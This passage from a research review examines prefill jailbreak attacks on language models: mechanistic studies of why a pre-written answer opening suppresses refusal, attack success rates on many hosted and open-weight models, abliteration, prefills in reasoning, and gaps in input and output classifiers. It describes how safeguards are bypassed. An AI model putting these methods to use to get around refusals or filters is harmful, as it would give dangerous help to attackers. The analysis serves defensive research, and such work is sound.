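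Disturbing the answer in other ways can also bring back a refusal. In one test, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the answer with the average activation for harmful requests, and the model refused every time. It also refused every time when Kwon used the average for harmless requests. Kwon concludes that either replacement breaks the continuation, and the model then goes back to refusing. In a separate test, the harm direction produced refusals 48% of the time, compared with an average of 14% for random vectors of the same size, though some random vectors reached 60%.

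A richer intervention worked better. Kwon averaged Qwen's activations over the early generated tokens, once without the prefill, when the model was refusing, and once with it. The difference is

$$d = s_{\text{plain}} - s_{\text{attack}}$$

Kwon calculated $d$ from 260 harmful requests and added it to Qwen's activations on 100 others during the attack. The refusal rate rose from about 0% to 74%, while a random vector of the same size left it at 0%. In Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with $d$ and 2% with the random vector. On harmless requests with the prefill, adding $d$ to Qwen's activations raised refusals only from 12% to 18%.

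These early activations can determine whether the model refuses. But $s_{\text{plain}}$ comes from tokens at which the model was already writing a refusal, so the difference probably includes information about refusal wording. Adding the difference may make the model write those words without restarting whatever process led to the refusal.

Kwon also placed harmless openings after the same harmful requests. When the answer began with "Sure, here is a poem about", the model rarely refused, but it produced no harmful instructions, compared with 47% of answers that did in the attack. "Here's a fun fact:" also led to few or no refusals. Almost any opening seems able to prevent a refusal, because the answer has already started as something else. Whether the answer becomes harmful depends on what the opening leads to.

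### Blocking attention to the opening

The model might continue harmfully because later tokens keep reading the prefill, or because the prefill influences the first generated token and the rest follows from that. To test this, Kwon reduced the attention that generated tokens pay to the prefill. A head assigns each earlier token a score $s$, and its share of attention is proportional to $e^s$. Since

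$$e^{s + \ln(1-\lambda)} = (1-\lambda)\,e^s$$

adding $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the score reduces the token's weight by the fraction $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the connection completely. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt. The table shows what happened in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Attention removed | Refusals | Answers flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
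| None | 3% | 51% |
| From early generated tokens to the prefill | 24% | 18% |
| From later generated tokens to the prefill | 4% | 53% |
| From all generated tokens to the prefill | 29% | 3% |
| From early generated tokens to other prompt tokens | 1% | 50% |

So the harmful continuation depends on the model attending back to the opening while it generates its first few words. This can't be the only way the opening affects the answer, because the model computes the first generated token at the last token of the prefill, before the intervention removes any attention. Halving the attention instead of removing it had no effect.

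Many of the answers in the table are neither refusals nor flagged as harmful. The automatic rule that flagged answers missed many harmful ones, so their true share is probably higher. Still, removing attention to the prefill throughout the answer reduced flagged answers by 48 percentage points and added only 26 points of refusals, so the model often stopped producing harmful instructions without going back to a refusal.

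Kwon then repeated the experiment on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, which has had no safety training. Removing early attention to the prefill cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, the same change cut it from 68% to 30%, while the control cut it only to 66%. The opening therefore affects the continuation in much the same way when the model has no trained refusal. Kwon calls this passive conditioning, meaning that the model continues the text because of what is already written, and no safety mechanism has to be suppressed.

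Safety training did make some difference. When blocking attention reduced the probability of the harmful next token, Kwon measured how much of the lost probability went to tokens that begin a refusal:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}$$

The result was 0.24 in the safety-trained model and 0.03 in the base model. In the safety-trained model, the harmful continuation lost an average of 5.6 percentage points of probability, and about 1.3 of those points went to refusal. Kwon interprets refusal as a fallback that the model sometimes reaches when it stops following the opening. A further test showed that the MLP layers help carry the effect of the prefill in both models, but it gave no sign that they send probability to refusals in particular.

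The refusals were also less consistent in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It refused 24% of requests under attack and 20% when early attention to the prefill was blocked. Blocking that attention did reduce flagged harmful content to 0%, compared with 23% in the control.

### Monitoring the request instead of the answer

If a prefill can't change the harm representation at the request, a monitor that reads that representation should work equally well during the attack. Kwon's probe flagged all the harmful requests in the test and none of the ordinary harmless ones. The probe receives the same activations with or without a prefill, so this result measures how well it recognises harmful requests, not how well it detects prefills. Kwon points out that an input classifier has the same advantage.

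The probe's accuracy also depended on wording. It gave harmful AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but unsafe XSTest requests averaged only 0.49. It wrongly flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the average score for unsafe XSTest requests rose to 0.89, but the false alarm rate rose to 64%.

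The monitor is also immune only to attacks on the assistant turn. Attacks that change the user's message, such as an incomplete prompt or the acrostic given to Haiku, can change the activations that the probe uses. Haiku's features for harmful requests were almost inactive before it answered the acrostic, so a similar monitor might have missed that request. Someone running an open-weight model can also remove the monitor.

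Kwon found that the harm direction was harder to use for restoring refusal than for monitoring. Adding it only in the answer brought refusals to 48% on harmful requests and 12% on harmless ones. Adding it at every token raised these to 58% and 40%, probably because it also changed how the model read the request. No tested setting made the model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones.

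### How the refusal signal changes along the prefill

Kwon's monitor reads activations at one fixed point. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) instead tracks signals of harm and refusal from the marker that opens the assistant turn, through each token of the prefill, and into the model's own continuation.

They used the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues published earlier in 2026 for relating a model's activations to words. It estimates how much a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the activations at the final layer $N$:

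$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{N}_{t'}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

The average covers many texts, tokens $t$, and positions $t'$ at or after $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result to vocabulary scores shows which words the activation tends to promote. Yang and colleagues worked backwards from words such as "sorry" and "cannot" to find directions for refusal, and from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" to find one for harm. They scaled the scores so that harmless requests and answers averaged zero.

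Both signals weakened as the prefill got longer, but the refusal signal weakened faster, which Yang and colleagues call refusal-state erosion. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal could fall to the level of a harmless conversation while the harm signal stayed above that level. When an attack failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly as the model continued than when it succeeded.

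Yang and colleagues show this mainly in a plot and report few numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the two curves vary between requests or models. The signals also rely on chosen lists of words. A token in the middle of a set of instructions would naturally do little to promote "sorry", whether or not the instructions were harmful.

Kwon had a similar problem when measuring the harm direction at the start of an answer, because the score depended heavily on the words at the position being measured. It fell from 2.80 without a prefill to 0.22 with "Sure, here is", which looked like a loss of the harm signal, but it fell further, to −0.82, with "Here's a fun fact:". Kwon therefore stopped treating the score as evidence of how the attack works. The same check on *J-Anchor* would compare harmful and harmless openings of equal length after the same harmful request. If the refusal signal fell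 equally fast in both, the fall would be a general effect of starting an answer.

### Restoring the refusal signal

Yang and colleagues' defence, also called J-Anchor, records the signals at the marker that opens the assistant turn, before the prefill can affect them. If the average of the stronger signal over three selected layers is above a threshold, the defence becomes active. It sets a target for each refusal direction $i$:

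$$z_i^\star = \rho \max(z_{a,R,i},\, z_{a,H})$$

Here $z_{a,R,i}$ is the refusal signal at the marker, $z_{a,H}$ is the harm signal there, and $\rho$ sets the strength. At each token of the prefill, the defence adds enough of the refusal direction to bring the current signal to the target. Once the model is writing its own answer, the defence acts only when the signal drops below its original level.

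The researchers describe this as restoring the refusal that the prefill removed, but it raises the refusal signal above its original level. They set $\rho$ to 3 for three of the models and 2 for Gemma. For example, if the original refusal signal is 1.0 and the harm signal is 1.5, $\rho = 3$ gives a target of 4.5, more than four times the original refusal signal. The defence's success therefore doesn't show that returning the signal to its original level would be enough.

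The table shows how often attacks succeeded on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and how often models refused harmless XSTest questions. Each cell gives the result without J-Anchor, then with it. The long prefill contained the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer written by another model.

| Model | Short fixed prefill | 500-token prefill | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
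| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 7.6% → 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B-IT | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% | 6.0% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% | 4.0% → 5.6% |

These are large effects on recent models, and a second judge gave broadly similar results. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems also stayed close to those of the unmodified models. The main comparisons covered short and long prefills, but not attackers who knew about the defence and tried to get around it. The harmless questions came without prefills, so the over-refusal figures don't measure how J-Anchor would affect a legitimate prefill, such as the opening of a JSON answer.

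How J-Anchor compares with other defences depends on which judge assesses the answers. Zhang and colleagues' method interrupts an answer and uses a classifier to check it for harm. According to one judge, this method made Gemma refuse 60.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 16.0% for J-Anchor. According to the other judge, the figures were 12.8% and 15.6%, so J-Anchor had no advantage.

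To test whether the refusal directions mattered, Yang and colleagues replaced them with random ones. Under the short prefill, the attack then succeeded 49.5% of the time in Llama, 45.4% in Qwen3.5 and 34.5% in Qwen3, far more often than with J-Anchor. In Gemma, however, random directions reduced the success rate to 0.3%. Some of Kwon's random vectors also brought back refusals. In Gemma at least, disturbing the activations seems to be enough to stop the attack.

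The Jacobian lens may also matter less than the way the defence uses it. A version that instead used a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests, much like the refusal direction, lowered Llama's attack success rate to 1.3% for the short prefill and 4.5% for the long one. Adding a fixed amount of a refusal direction gave a rate of 42.8% for the short prefill and made Llama refuse 60.8% of harmless XSTest questions. Adjusting the strength to each request and token probably accounts for much of the benefit, although the two versions also differed in other settings.

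### Competition, conditioning or erosion

The three accounts partly describe the same process. In a weak sense, competition is almost unavoidable, because a token's logit is the sum of contributions from many parts of the model, and some favour refusal while others favour continuing. Deng and colleagues found heads with such opposing effects. A stronger claim would be that the push to refuse remains about as strong after the prefill, but the push to continue outweighs it.

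The results in the other two papers don't fit the stronger claim well. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell close to its level in a harmless conversation, and Kwon found that only a little probability moved to refusals when the prefill's influence weakened. But some tendency to refuse must remain in Llama-2-7B-Chat, since disabling three safety heads during the jailbreak raised the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 34%.

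Kwon's results on base models are sometimes hard to use as evidence against the competition explanation, because Deng and colleagues attribute the drive to continue to pretraining, so we would expect it in a base model. The results are evidence against the idea that a prefill works by switching off a safety mechanism. They also count against applying an earlier explanation from a defence called JBShield, in which a "jailbreak concept" in the prompt overrides the model's recognition of harm. A prefill adds nothing to the prompt, as Kwon notes, so there is no place for such a concept.

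The papers seem to conflict more directly over single attention heads, though both results can be right. Kwon disabled each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one at a time, and the model still refused every harmful request. Deng and colleagues found that disabling one safety head in Llama raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 20.8%. Kwon's test had no prefill, so the model was probably far more likely to refuse than comply, and losing one head could leave its answer unchanged. Deng and colleagues' model was under attack, where a small change could switch some answers between refusal and compliance. The difference between the models may also matter.

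Kwon also searched for a single direction that separates refusals from answers when all the requests are harmful and have the same weak opening. The best one had an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, while a probe that could use all the activations reached about 0.85. In SmolLM2, a small model from another family, one direction was enough. The decision to refuse or answer may therefore be spread across many components in some models and concentrated in others. This would also explain why Deng and colleagues' safety heads behaved differently in Llama and Qwen.

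Erosion and passive conditioning are easier to reconcile, because conditioning could explain why the refusal signal erodes. As the prefill gets longer, the model's activations increasingly reflect the text of a helpful answer, and the refusal signal falls. Yang and colleagues found that longer prefills succeed more often, which fits both accounts.

But the refusal signal doesn't steadily fade in every harmful answer that has begun. Haiku had not recognised the disguised request beforehand, so its signals of harm grew as it wrote, and it refused after the full stop. Yang and colleagues' finding that the signal recovers in failed attacks is compatible with this. None of the papers reports whether the recovery comes at the ends of sentences. Deng and colleagues stopped at 32 tokens, and Kwon's main tests of the mechanism covered 18.

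All three papers are preprints, and most of their experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, Kwon found a strong harm signal during a successful attack and no single component whose removal selectively turned off refusal, but did not repeat the attention experiment. The finding that models can recognize harm without refusing has the best support, since it appears across several model families and with different measurements. The claim that refusal is only a fallback rests largely on two small models, and the refusals did not return in the 7B chat model. Kwon suggests training matched models with shallow and deep refusal and repeating the attention experiment on both, to test whether more thorough safety training makes refusal stronger than a fallback.

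## How often prefill attacks succeed

Reported success rates for prefill attacks range from almost zero to over 99%. The rate varies greatly between models and also depends on the opening words the attacker supplies, the number of attempts and how success is judged. The attacker also needs a way to put text in the assistant turn, which some services no longer provide.

### Where an attacker can write the opening

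The developer of an open-weight model can't stop people from prefilling its answers once the weights are public. Nor can the developer rely on separate safety filters, because a person who runs the model locally can switch them off, as *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) points out.

The provider of a hosted model decides whether users can prefill its answers. Anthropic no longer accepts prefills for its newer Claude models. DeepSeek has offered prefilling as a documented feature. Its own service still accepted prefills in May 2026, when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine used them against DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

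Sources disagree about whether OpenAI's models accept prefills. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* that models after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4o, do not support them. But Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, lists GPT-4o among the models that accepted a prefill.

The two may use "support" in different senses. A service can accept a conversation that ends with an assistant message but then add the marker that closes that message. The model would then read the attacker's text as a finished turn and start a new one instead of continuing from the last word. The text might still influence the answer, but it would not be a prefill in the sense used here.

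In Do's test of 11 models from four providers, three of the providers rejected the prefill before it reached the model. Such a block stops the attack on that service but doesn't make the model any better at stopping partway through a harmful answer. If several companies host the same open-weight model, each has to add its own block.

### Tests of hosted models

Struppek and colleagues credit Vega and colleagues with first showing, in 2023, that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion combined prefills with text added to the user's message. Most early studies covered only a few models and a few kinds of prefill.

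Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, that simple, readable text succeeded much more often at the start of the output than at the end of the user's message. It also worked much better than a prompt that asked the model to produce the text itself. Deng and colleagues' experiment with one phrase in two places also suggests that position matters.

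Li and colleagues made this comparison on six hosted models, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They used the same opening for every request. As controls, they put unrelated text in the assistant turn, or used the user's turn to ask for an answer that began with a particular phrase. The table shows attack success rates as scored by a model judge.

| Model | Fixed opening | Unrelated opening | Opening only requested |
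|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 36.5% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

The last column resembles the prefix injection that Wei and colleagues used in 2023, when a user could still get a harmful answer by asking the model to open cheerfully. By 2025 simply asking hardly ever worked. A model can learn to refuse such a request at the start of its reply, but in a prefill attack the attacker has already written the start.

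The unrelated openings also prefilled the assistant turn but seldom led to harmful answers. Kwon found the same with openings about poems and fun facts. So the attack depends on what the opening commits the model to, as well as on skipping the usual first words of a refusal.

The low rates for Claude are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues tailored the opening to each request and allowed repeated attempts, the success rate rose to 99.6% for DeepSeek V3 but only to 12.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's answers often broke off after a few words in these tests, and the researchers suspect a separate filter stopped them. If they are right, the rate reflects the whole service and is weaker evidence about the model itself. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4, seldom refused after the 100-token prefill that Zhang and colleagues used.

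Every model that accepted a prefill showed some weakness in Do's tests, but the success rates were low. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 15.7%, and GPT-4o-mini was the most resistant. In the earlier test, the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash was about three times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google may have improved the model between versions, but the tests also differ in other ways, so the drop is weak evidence of progress.

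### Fifty open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues ran the largest test so far, on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, with five variants of each.

Two guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text, scored every answer from 0 to 1. An answer counted as a success only if both scores were at least 0.8. With $h(r,a,v)$ as the lower score for request $r$, strategy $a$ and variant $v$, a strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five variants does:

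$$S(r,a) = \max_{v}\ \mathbb{1}\left[h(r,a,v) \geq 0.8\right]$$

The researchers then report two rates over the set $R$ of requests:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a}\ S(r,a)$$

The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who uses the same strategy for every request and tries five variants, while the any-strategy rate applies to one who tries every strategy and variant, a total of 115 attempts per request.

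So many attempts can make a rare failure look common. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. Then the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 10\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{115} \approx 90\%$$

for 5 and 115 attempts. The researchers therefore gave each model the same number of attempts without a prefill. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests in this baseline. An independent chance of about 1.5% per attempt would have been enough to produce that figure.

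Without prefills, most of the large recent models did much better, with Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refusing most often. Prefills removed nearly all of this advantage. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Instruct. When attackers could try every strategy, the success rate came close to 100% for nearly all models.

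Qwen3-Next Thinking, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before it answers, was the main exception. The best single strategy worked against it on about 32% of requests, and all the strategies combined worked on 75%.

A person with the weights can also get past refusal training without a prefill, by editing the refusal direction out of the weights, which is called abliteration. Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated versions of three models without prefills, making five attempts per request. The success rates were 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b, roughly the same as prefills achieved with all strategies combined.

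GPT-5.2 also compared the prefilled models' answers with those of their abliterated versions for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled model's answer better in 86.9% of cases. It rated the abliterated version's answer better in 85.8% of cases for Qwen Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen Thinking. A prefill is simpler to use than an abliterated model, but with some models it leads to less detailed answers.

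### The opening and the model

Across six recent models, an opening that agreed to help in general terms succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average. One that also named the topic of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings that scrambled or broke up the text did badly.

A generic phrase is therefore a poor test of whether a recent model can withstand prefills. "Sure, here is" stopped nearly all refusals in the small models that Kwon studied, but a developer who tried only a phrase like this on a newer model could wrongly conclude that the model was fairly safe.

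The effect of a prefill's length is hard to separate from the effect of its content. Longer prefills worked better in tests by Qi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, but they were taken from answers to the same requests, so they also contained much more harmful material. A long prefill with little content might do no better than a short one that names the topic. Struppek and colleagues list the effect of length as a question for later work.

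Models of different sizes in the same family mostly had similar any-strategy success rates. Many of these rates were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference to appear. The result rules out the possibility that larger models resist prefills much better, but a comparison with fewer attempts could still reveal a modest benefit.

In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that this may be related to a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. But the large DeepSeek-R1 and both gpt-oss models also use this kind of design, and gpt-oss showed no such trend. Differences in training seem at least as likely to be the cause.

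### Prefills placed in the reasoning

In a reasoning model, special tokens separate the reasoning from the final answer, and an attacker can put a prefill in either.

Struppek and colleagues mainly put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When the attack worked on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking or the Qwen models, nearly all the harmful content appeared in the reasoning. It was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or code. Many of the models then refused in the final answer.

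These models could return to refusing when the reasoning ended, much as Haiku could at a full stop. Some of the reasoning models described earlier instead became less inclined to refuse at that point, but they had considered the request in their own words, whereas here the attacker had started the reasoning for them. A late refusal does not undo the harm if the user can read the reasoning, as anyone running an open-weight model can.

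The gpt-oss models responded differently. When the prefill was in the reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to only 25% of requests, even with all the strategies combined. It usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. But when the reasoning was empty and the prefill was in the final answer, both gpt-oss models gave harmful answers to at least 99% of requests. The resistance of gpt-oss-120b evidently depended on being able to reason about the request before answering.

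This fits the results for Qwen3-Next, whose reasoning version resisted prefills much better than its non-reasoning version. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 also reason, and the best attack strategy succeeded on more than 90% of requests for both. Reasoning probably helps only if the model has been trained to use it to assess requests.

Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 mathematics problems, but most kinds of prefill lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell by an average of 14.8 points. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning, lost little accuracy on the mathematics problems except when the prefill disrupted the text.

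The researchers then wrote openings to suit particular models. These succeeded 92.2% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, whose scores fell by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the success rate rose from about 32% to 54.8%. Tailoring the openings took little effort, so a low success rate with general-purpose openings may be a poor guide to how well a model would resist an attacker who had studied it.

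### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI has since tested newer models. *Security Stress Test* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other terrorism. Prefill attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

The attack also used access to the system message, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, so the prefill may not account for the whole effect. Another jailbreak, already published for an earlier DeepSeek model, needed only the user's message and succeeded 100% of the time. DeepSeek's hosted model would therefore still have been easy to attack if the company had stopped accepting prefills.

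Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro. The technology news site IT之家 (IT Home) reported that Moonshot published the weights on 5 November 2026. The model then ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on Agent Arena, which compares models on long tasks from real users.

Four days later, FAR.AI published a test by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The same short text worked in every area they tested.

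The rate of "up to" 99.4% is a maximum, so the average could be lower. Even so, the gap between the two figures is so large that knowing the model refuses direct requests barely helps us predict what it does once an answer has begun.

In the study of 50 models, openings that expressed general agreement did poorly, and openings that named the topic did better. But the fixed text stays the same across chemistry, biology and computer security, so an opening can apparently work almost every time without naming the topic of the request. One person could find such an opening, and many others could copy it with no further effort.

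Few people can run this model at home. According to IT之家, the weights are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too much for a single consumer graphics card. An attacker would need expensive hardware, rented servers or a hosted service that accepts prefills. This limits who can use the attack, but it would not stop a well-funded group, and Moonshot cannot recall the weights to fix the problem.

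### How scoring changes the result

Suppose that a prefill attack produces 100 answers. Ten refuse at once, 30 give one harmful sentence and then refuse, 20 agree to help but contain nothing useful, and 40 give detailed harmful help. The same answers lead to four different success rates, depending on what counts:

| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the first few words | 90% |
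| Any harmful content | 70% |
| No refusal phrase anywhere | 60% |
| Detailed harmful help | 40% |

These numbers are invented, but real results show similar gaps. When Kwon tested a small Qwen model, it almost never refused, yet the automatic rule flagged only about half of its answers as harmful.

Li and colleagues measured the success rate of their fixed opening with both a model judge and string matching. String matching gave a higher rate than the judge for Gemini 2.0 Flash (66.4% compared with 48.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22.9% compared with 12.1%), but a lower rate for Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental (28.7% compared with 36.5%). Despite this exception, the researchers state that string matching consistently gave higher rates, perhaps because a model can repeat harmful words while refusing.

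Their description of the string test is also puzzling. They say an answer counted as a success if it contained any of 574 harmful strings from AdvBench, but a rate of 99.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo would be surprising if the model had to reproduce one of those strings exactly. They may have searched for refusal phrases instead, as many studies that use AdvBench do, so the judge's figures are safer to use.

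Struppek and colleagues set a stricter standard for content than Kim and colleagues, who counted any harm score above zero. Struppek's team required two judges to agree that the answer gave strong, practical help. The judges did not see the prefill, so the attacker's words could not count against the model. However, an answer that starts mid-sentence can be hard to understand without its beginning.

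The same study uses a more lenient standard for late refusals, counting harmful reasoning as a successful attack even if the model refuses in its final answer. This makes sense for an open-weight model, because the attacker can read the whole output. If a hosted service showed users only the final answer, the attacker would see much less, and the same output could reasonably count as a failed attack.

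None of these rules checks whether the instructions would work. Struppek and colleagues did not verify the facts in the harmful answers, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That is less certain for gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning skipped, because it became much worse at mathematics. However, many of the requests required knowledge more than reasoning.

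Chance affects the measured success rate less than the choice of rule does. With 179 requests, a measured rate of 92% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Differences of two or three points between strong attacks may therefore be due to chance, but chance cannot explain a jump from 0.3% to 99.4% in a test of any reasonable size.

A model that refuses everything scores well on a measure that counts only harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to avoid this. It combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which models answer harmless ones, and gives more weight to refusals. The company runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as an attacker could. One of the index's five parts tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. The index combines all these results into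 one score, so a high score is not evidence that a model would resist a prefill.

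## When safety classifiers miss an answer that has already begun

Companies that host chatbots often run a classifier in addition to relying on the model's own refusals. A classifier is a separate filter that scores text for harm and can block it. One that looks for harmful requests can recognise the best-known form of prefill attack as easily as it recognises an ordinary harmful request, because the attacker leaves the request in the user's turn in plain words. People sometimes claim that such a classifier will miss prefill attacks because the attack is in the answer, but this is true only of some related attacks, depending on which text the classifier receives and when.

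### What each classifier reads

An input classifier reads the request before the model starts to answer. An output classifier reads the answer, either while the model is writing it or once it is complete. An exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together.

Anthropic has built all three. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, combined an input classifier with an output classifier. Both are language models that the researchers fine-tuned on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The input classifier receives the conversation inside a set of instructions that ask whether any of it is harmful. The instructions end by starting the classifier's reply with "The dialog was", so the next words give the verdict. (This is itself a prefill, put to good use.)

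The output classifier scores the answer again after every token, and the service stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Because it scores the answer without the request, attackers learned to have the model answer in code words that look innocent on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then checks each batch of answer tokens together with the request as the model writes them.

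A prefill belongs to the assistant's turn but arrives with the request, so a service could pass it to the input classifier, the output classifier, both or neither. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for their input classifier cover the assistant's turns as well as the user's, "including any partial or truncated responses". That classifier would therefore check a prefill if the service passed it on.

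An output classifier that receives only the newly generated tokens may not get the words that identify the topic. If the prefill is "The best way to lift a red wine stain is to", the generated text starts at "blot it" and never mentions a stain.

### Four cases

The table shows which classifiers could catch each kind of attack, based on what each classifier reads rather than on test results. "Can catch it" means that the text the classifier reads contains evidence of the attack, not that the classifier will recognise it.

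| Where the harm is | Input classifier | Output classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a plain request, followed by a prefill | Can catch it, because the request is unchanged | Can catch it once the answer becomes harmful | Can catch it in the request or in the answer |
| Only in the prefill | Misses it if it reads only the user's turn | Can catch it, more easily if it also reads the prefill | Can catch it, more easily if it also reads the prefill |
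| In a request that breaks off mid-sentence | May miss it if the fragment doesn't reveal its aim | Can catch it, but may read only the second half of the sentence | Can catch it, with both halves in view |
| In a topic that becomes explicit only in the answer | Likely to miss it, unless the disguise looks suspicious | Can catch it once the answer names the topic | Can catch it at the same point, with the disguise as further evidence |

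The first case is the ordinary prefill attack. Kwon's monitor kept working during the attack for the same reason that an input classifier can, and Kwon cites Llama Guard as an existing example of such a classifier. Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2023, is a language model that checks both requests and answers. It became one of the most widely used open filters.

Alibaba's Qwen Team tested two later versions of Llama Guard for its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It measured them by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.0 on HarmBench and 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, two sets of plainly harmful requests. A prefill does not change the request, so a service that ran this filter on those requests would have stopped nearly all the attacks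 before the model wrote anything.

Llama Guard 3 did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, with a score of 53.8. Part of the gap comes from the test sets' different policies on what counts as harmful. On answers, Llama Guard 3 averaged 70.7 and the newer Llama Guard 4 averaged 67.5, compared with 83.9 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. The comparison slightly favours Qwen3Guard, because the team counted the better of its two settings on each test set. These tests used complete answers, which Llama Guard was built to read, so they don't show how well it would do on half an answer or one that an attacker had started.

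The incomplete prompts that Kim and colleagues tested are a mild form of the third case. Each contains a whole harmful question before the unfinished phrase, so an input classifier has plenty of evidence. It would have less if the sentence broke off before revealing its aim. A classifier may also need formatting that the prompt lacks. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores a request at the marker that closes the user's turn, the only point where the team trained it to do so. A base model run without a chat template has no such marker, so the host would have to add one for the classifier.

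The acrostic given to Haiku is an example of the fourth case, since the word "bomb" first appeared in the answer. An input classifier might still detect the disguise. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the topic. If the input classifier misses the disguise, the evidence has to come from the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that when attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, the attack often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the model put the pieces back together.

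### Judging half a sentence

Suppose again that cleaning advice is forbidden. An answer that has only reached "The best way to lift a red wine stain is to" contains no advice. A few words later, after "blot it and cover it with salt", the user has all of it. A classifier that judges only the text so far will tend to stop the answer late, while one that predicts the finished answer must do so from very little evidence.

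Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict. Every partial answer gets the label of the finished one, so the training loss includes a term for each token:

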